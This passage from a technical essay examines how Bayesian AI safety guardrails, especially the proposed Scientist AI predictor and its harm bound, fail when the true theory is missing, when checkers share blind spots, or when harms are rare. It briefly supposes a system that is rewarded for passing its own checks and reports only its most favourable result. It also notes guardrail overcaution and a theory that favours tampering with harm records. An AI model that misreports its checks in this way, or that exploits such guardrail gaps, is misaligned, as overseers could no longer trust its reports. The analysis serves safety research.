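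Farhang and colleagues describe no correction for the number of plots and comparisons, and it is hard to see how they could count them. Their main protection is the leave-one-out score, which penalises a single model for overfitting, but the best of many scores is still too high on average. If twenty equally good models had scores with independent errors of standard deviation 2, the best would beat the average by about 3.7 points. Chance selection could therefore explain the system's advantage over experts on three small datasets, which ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points, but not a gain of 734 points. An agent could explore one half of the data freely and then test its few best criticisms on the other half, so that the correction would need to cover only those few.

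New experiments provide the same protection without the need to set data aside. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that keeps a pool of candidate models, weights them by approximate posterior probability, and chooses the experiment for which their predictions differ most. If the best model predicts the new result badly or is a poor fit to all the results so far, a language model proposes new candidates. The system then fits them and reweights the pool.

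A false alarm does little harm here, because it only adds candidate models, which are still weighted by how well they predict the data. The greater risk is in that weighting. It uses the probability a model gives to the data, averaged over the model's prior, which penalises needless flexibility but does not account for the language model having written the candidate after seeing those data. This is how the earlier catch-all hypothesis, that one exact sequence of tosses was bound to occur, reached a probability of 99.9 per cent. A good fit to the result that prompted a candidate is therefore weak evidence for it, and a better test is how well it predicts the next experiment.

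Murphy tried the system on simulated chemical reactions, where it started with three measurements and chose 22 more. In one example, the system proposed new laws after 6 and 15 measurements because the existing ones fit poorly, and a law from the second round sharply reduced the error on unseen conditions. Overall, the system needed substantially fewer experiments than its rivals to predict well, but it did not always find a good law. For one reaction, its best candidate after 15 measurements had an error of 0.115, more than twice the passing limit, while a rival method that searches for equations had an error of 0.018.

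## How far a learned world model can diagnose its own misspecification

A learned world model can lack the right hypothesis, as the two-hypothesis coin model did, but nobody can read through its hypotheses to see what is missing. The Scientist AI proposal is a useful test case because it states many of its assumptions mathematically, so readers can see what depends on the model being right.

### What the Scientist AI predictor computes

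The predictor takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$, written in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and returns a probability that $y$ is true. Training aims at the posterior probability

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

where $P_0$ is a prior over causal models of the world that favours short descriptions, and $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ records. Most records state only that someone made a claim. In an example from Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, it is false that the Sun revolves around the Earth but true that Ptolemy wrote so. The predictor has to infer whether the claim itself is true.

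A neural network $Q$ approximates the posterior $P_n$, so an answer can be wrong because the approximation is poor or because the posterior itself is wrong. More computing power reduces only the approximation error. Bengio and colleagues propose safety margins for this error. If it is at most 0.2 percentage points, a system meant to block risks above 1 per cent can block everything with an estimated risk above 0.8 per cent. The margin does not help if the posterior assigns a probability of one in a million to a harm whose real probability is 10 per cent.

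When discussing errors in the posterior, Bengio and colleagues assume that the hypothesis class contains at least one correct causal model. They argue that natural language, mathematics and code can together express every known scientific model.

Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. For example, an increase in probability from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent raises the log-odds by 1.1.

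The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous network, meaning one whose guarded answers add too much harm over the whole deployment. The bound is the largest share of dangerous networks among untrained networks with similar loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could raise that share.

However, the theorem measures harm with $P_n$, so a network that exactly reproduces a mistaken posterior counts as safe if that posterior assigns a low probability to harm. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. They also exclude harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computing power.

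Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that has 100 safety-critical exchanges with each of 100 users, where one network in a hundred would wrongly approve any given exchange. If the errors were independent, only one network in $10^{20{,}000}$ would approve all 10,000. They offer this as a rough guide, and their theorem does not assume independence. But if every theory in the posterior omits how a certain kind of reassurance harms people, an honest network could misjudge all 10,000 exchanges for the same reason.

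### The harm bound and the step that fails

An earlier result aims at the true probability of harm. In a posterior average, many theories that predict no harm can outvote the one that is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore use the highest harm probability among the theories that remain plausible. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $z$ the data so far. The argument has four steps:

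1. By Bayes' rule,
$$\frac{P(\tau^*)}{P(\tau^*\mid z)}=\frac{p(z)}{p(z\mid\tau^*)}$$
The right-hand side is the capital of someone who starts with £1 and uses the whole model's predictions to bet against the true theory.
2. By Ville's inequality, this capital ever reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$.
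3. Rank the theories by posterior probability. Keep each one that has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, the true theory always stays in this set whenever step 2 holds.
4. The true probability of harm is therefore no higher than the highest harm probability in the set.

If the true theory has a prior probability of 0.01 and $\delta=0.05$, its posterior probability has a 95 per cent chance of never falling below 0.0005.

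If the true theory is missing, $P(\tau^*)$ is zero. Step 2 then reduces to the fact that a probability cannot be negative, and no positive $\alpha$ satisfies step 3. Step 4 fails because the set may contain no theory that predicts as much harm as the true theory. Suppose that heads is the harmful outcome, the model allows heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and the true probability is 0.9. The supposed upper limit on the probability of harm is then at most 0.6, however many times the coin is tossed.

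A predictive check could detect this failure. An e-process that bets on 0.9 would typically raise an alarm within about 15 tosses, and the operator would then know to stop relying on the limit. Passing the check would not restore the guarantee, because a theory missing from the model could predict the same observations but more harm.

A true theory with a very small prior causes the opposite problem. Suppose the prior halves with each extra bit of description and the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe. For $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below about $10^{-302}$. Suppose another theory agrees with the truth on everything observed so far but uses 50 more bits to predict that the next action will be catastrophic. Its posterior probability is $2^{-50}$ times that of the true theory, so it stays in the set no matter how much data arrive, and the guardrail blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues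 list how to limit this overcaution as an open problem.

The experiment tested the guardrail on a simulated agent choosing among ten actions. The rewards depended on ten unknown binary weights, which gave 1,024 equally probable theories, and a reward above a threshold counted as harm. When $\alpha$ was near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. When $\alpha$ was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 0.5. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail based on the posterior average. The true theory was always among the 1,024, so the experiment did not test misspecification.

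### Errors about quantities that nobody observes

Suppose a drug injures one patient in 100, but only a tenth of the injuries reach the hospital's records. The records then show one injury per 1,000 patients. A model that assumes complete records and a risk of one in 1,000 predicts the same data equally well, so more records don't change the odds between the two explanations from their prior value. If the prior excludes incomplete recording, the posterior settles on the wrong risk, and no check on the records can reveal the error. Checking on 300 patients at home could reveal it, because this would find three injuries on average, while the model expects 0.3.

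Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar pair of theories, one about whether harm has occurred and one about whether harm has been recorded. The data cannot distinguish them while the recording works. If the recording fails, the data favour the theory about records, which is the wrong one for safety. A small enough $\alpha$ will probably keep both theories in the cautious set until the recording fails. If the theory about real harm also treats tampering with the records as harmful, the system can try to avoid tampering in the first place. This defence requires a prior that includes both theories.

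People's intentions and beliefs are also unobservable, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the predictor can generally only infer probabilities for them. A wrong theory of someone's motives can go undetected indefinitely if it predicts the same behaviour as the right one.

### A checker that shares the model's blind spots

*The Case for Scientist AI*, an overview by LawZero, which is developing the system, illustrates the guardrail with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would. It then estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds the answer.

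The predictor that answers a query also supplies the guardrail's estimate of danger. Suppose a user asks whether a procedure makes a cleaning product, and none of the predictor's theories includes the procedure's toxic by-product. The predictor correctly answers that the procedure will probably work, and the guardrail finds no added danger because it relies on the same theories. Fornasiere and colleagues propose filtering dangerous queries with another instance of the system, but that instance would have the same gap.

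The probability that a hazard gets past both is

$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=\Pr(\text{predictor misses})\times\Pr(\text{checker misses}\mid\text{predictor misses})$$

If a network and its checker each miss 10 per cent of hazards independently, 1 per cent get past both, but 10 per cent still do if the checker is a copy of the network. A different network can fail in the same way if it uses the same features. For example, if both networks discard colour, neither can tell a red warning light from a green one. Agreement among networks trained on the same prior is also weak evidence that they are right, because they can share the same errors.

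Bengio and colleagues also suggest testing whether the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements. This could reveal that the network misunderstands a sentence. But it would not detect the error in a model that gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.4 in every language when the coin's true probability of heads is 0.9, because the model's answers are consistent.

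### A model that chooses its own tests

A system that treats the earlier twenty binary outcomes as independent represents the proportion of ones but not the number of switches between zero and one. If it proposes checks only on the quantities it represents, it will check the proportion, which it passes, and omit the check on the number of switches, which it fails.

This bias can arise without a hidden goal, because training that rewards a system for passing its own checks would encourage it to report only its most favourable result. Suppose ten independent checks each have a 30 per cent chance of detecting a fault. At least one will detect it 97 per cent of the time, but if the system reports only the most favourable result, the fault will appear in the report only when all ten checks detect it, about six times in a million. An outsider can prevent this by choosing the checks before seeing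 the results and requiring a report on all of them.

The Scientist AI design has a related weakness. Its Explainer component proposes hidden facts that may bear on a query, and the predictor can average over them to improve its answer. This averaging leaves out any hazard the Explainer never proposes. Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to consider whether a claim is true whenever the query involves someone making that claim, but this does not cover hazards that nobody has mentioned.

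### Rare harms

Suppose a harm has a true probability of 0.001 per trial, but the model puts it at 0.000001. The chance of seeing at least one case in $n$ trials is $1-0.999^n$. Setting this to 95 per cent gives

$$n=\frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.999}\approx 3{,}000$$

One case is then strong evidence against the model, which gives only a 0.3 per cent chance of any case in 3,000 trials. An e-process that bets on a rate of 0.001 would raise an alarm at the first case if it came within about 3,900 trials. But the alarm comes only after the harm has happened, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

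Seeing no cases in 3,000 trials is only modest reassurance. If the true probability were 0.0001, a hundred times the model's figure, there would still be a 74 per cent chance of seeing none.

Near misses can provide evidence of misspecification before the harm itself occurs. Suppose one near miss in 50 causes the harm. If the true probability of harm is 0.001 per trial, near misses occur in 5 per cent of trials, and 59 trials give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If the model includes the one-in-50 link, it predicts a near miss only once in 20,000 trials, so a single near miss would expose the error. This works only if people can recognise near misses and know how they relate to the harm.

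Average accuracy can hide queries on which the network is much more confident than the posterior. Bengio and colleagues argue that such queries become vanishingly rare with enough training, but they acknowledge that some may remain after any finite amount. If those few are the dangerous ones, the network could be unsafe despite a good average score.

### The designers' case for caution

The designers mainly reply that a posterior that accurately reflects uncertainty makes the guardrail cautious wherever the evidence is unclear. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and one predicts a 20 per cent chance of harm while the other predicts none. The average is 10 per cent, which is high enough to block most actions, and the 2024 rule would use 20 per cent. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to ambiguous language, arguing that a dangerous reading should raise the estimated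 risk if the evidence supports it.

This is a good answer to overconfidence about theories the model includes, but it doesn't help when a theory is missing or when training never finds a theory that has positive prior probability. Fornasiere and colleagues also want the system to average over competing theories without seeking an experiment to distinguish them. That removes one motive for interfering with the world, but leaves people to decide which experiments to run.

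Much of the design is still a proposal, and Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. They specify what the process that labels claims and facts must achieve, but don't give a complete algorithm for it. Neither of the two numbers in their safety theorem can be computed directly, and they note that a search for dangerous networks could show that a low estimate is wrong but could not certify that it is right. They also assume, without proof, that many individually acceptable answers won't add up to an unacceptable risk. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, and LawZero says that the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

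### Evidence from outside the model

An outside checker is most useful if its data and modelling approach differ from the predictor's. A chemical simulation, for example, might reveal a toxic by-product that the predictor missed. Two systems trained on the same texts may share omissions even if different companies built them. Developers could compare proposed checkers by removing all evidence of a known hazard from a trial predictor's training data and counting how often each checker detects the gap.

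Fresh outcomes provide evidence that neither the predictor nor its copies can supply. The operator records each forecast before the outcome is known, and an e-process tests the forecasts as the outcomes arrive. Two complications arise once people act on the forecasts:

- A forecast can change the outcome. If a 40 per cent forecast of an outbreak prompts vaccinations that cut the risk to 10 per cent, comparing the outcomes with 40 per cent would cause a false alarm. Bengio and colleagues want the released forecast to account for the effect of its own release, and that is the forecast to check.
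- Blocked actions produce no outcomes. The record can reveal harmful actions that the guardrail allowed, but not safe ones that it blocked.

The safety argument requires that training never reward a network for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore rule out choosing among saved versions of a network by how well they predicted outcomes after deployment, but they allow those outcomes to be added to a larger dataset for a later training run.

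Reserving some probability for unknown theories makes the system more cautious even before a check raises an alarm. As with any catch-all hypothesis, this requires assumptions about what those theories predict. Suppose the reserve is fixed at 1 per cent and harm is assumed to be certain under the unknown theories. Every estimate of the probability of harm is then at least 1 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1 per cent would block every action.

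The Scientist AI guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it, so a carelessly defined reserve would have the opposite effect. If harm is certain under the unknown theory whether or not the system answers, the earlier risks of 0.1 and 0.3 per cent become about 1.1 and 1.3 per cent. The rise in log-odds falls from 1.1 to 0.17, and the guardrail becomes more likely to release the answer. To avoid this, the reserve has to represent unknown harm caused by the answer itself.

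### Responding to an alarm

After an alarm, the simplest precaution is to stop answering the affected queries. The decision should follow a fixed rule outside the predictor, since a faulty model could also wrongly estimate the alarm's severity. If forecasts of drug side effects fail, the operator could suspend medical queries first, then use the Explainer's records to find other answers that relied on the same claims. Those records might not show every connection, because the network may contain information that it cannot express in words, as Bengio and colleagues accept.

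Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and say that cases where it carries its own risk need separate analysis. For example, if a hospital relies on the predictor to warn of sepsis, switching it off without restoring the previous procedure could lead to deaths.

The operator then has to find out what caused the alarm. If the model is missing a theory, more training or data won't supply it, so developers have to add new hypotheses and test the revised model on outcomes they didn't use to revise it.
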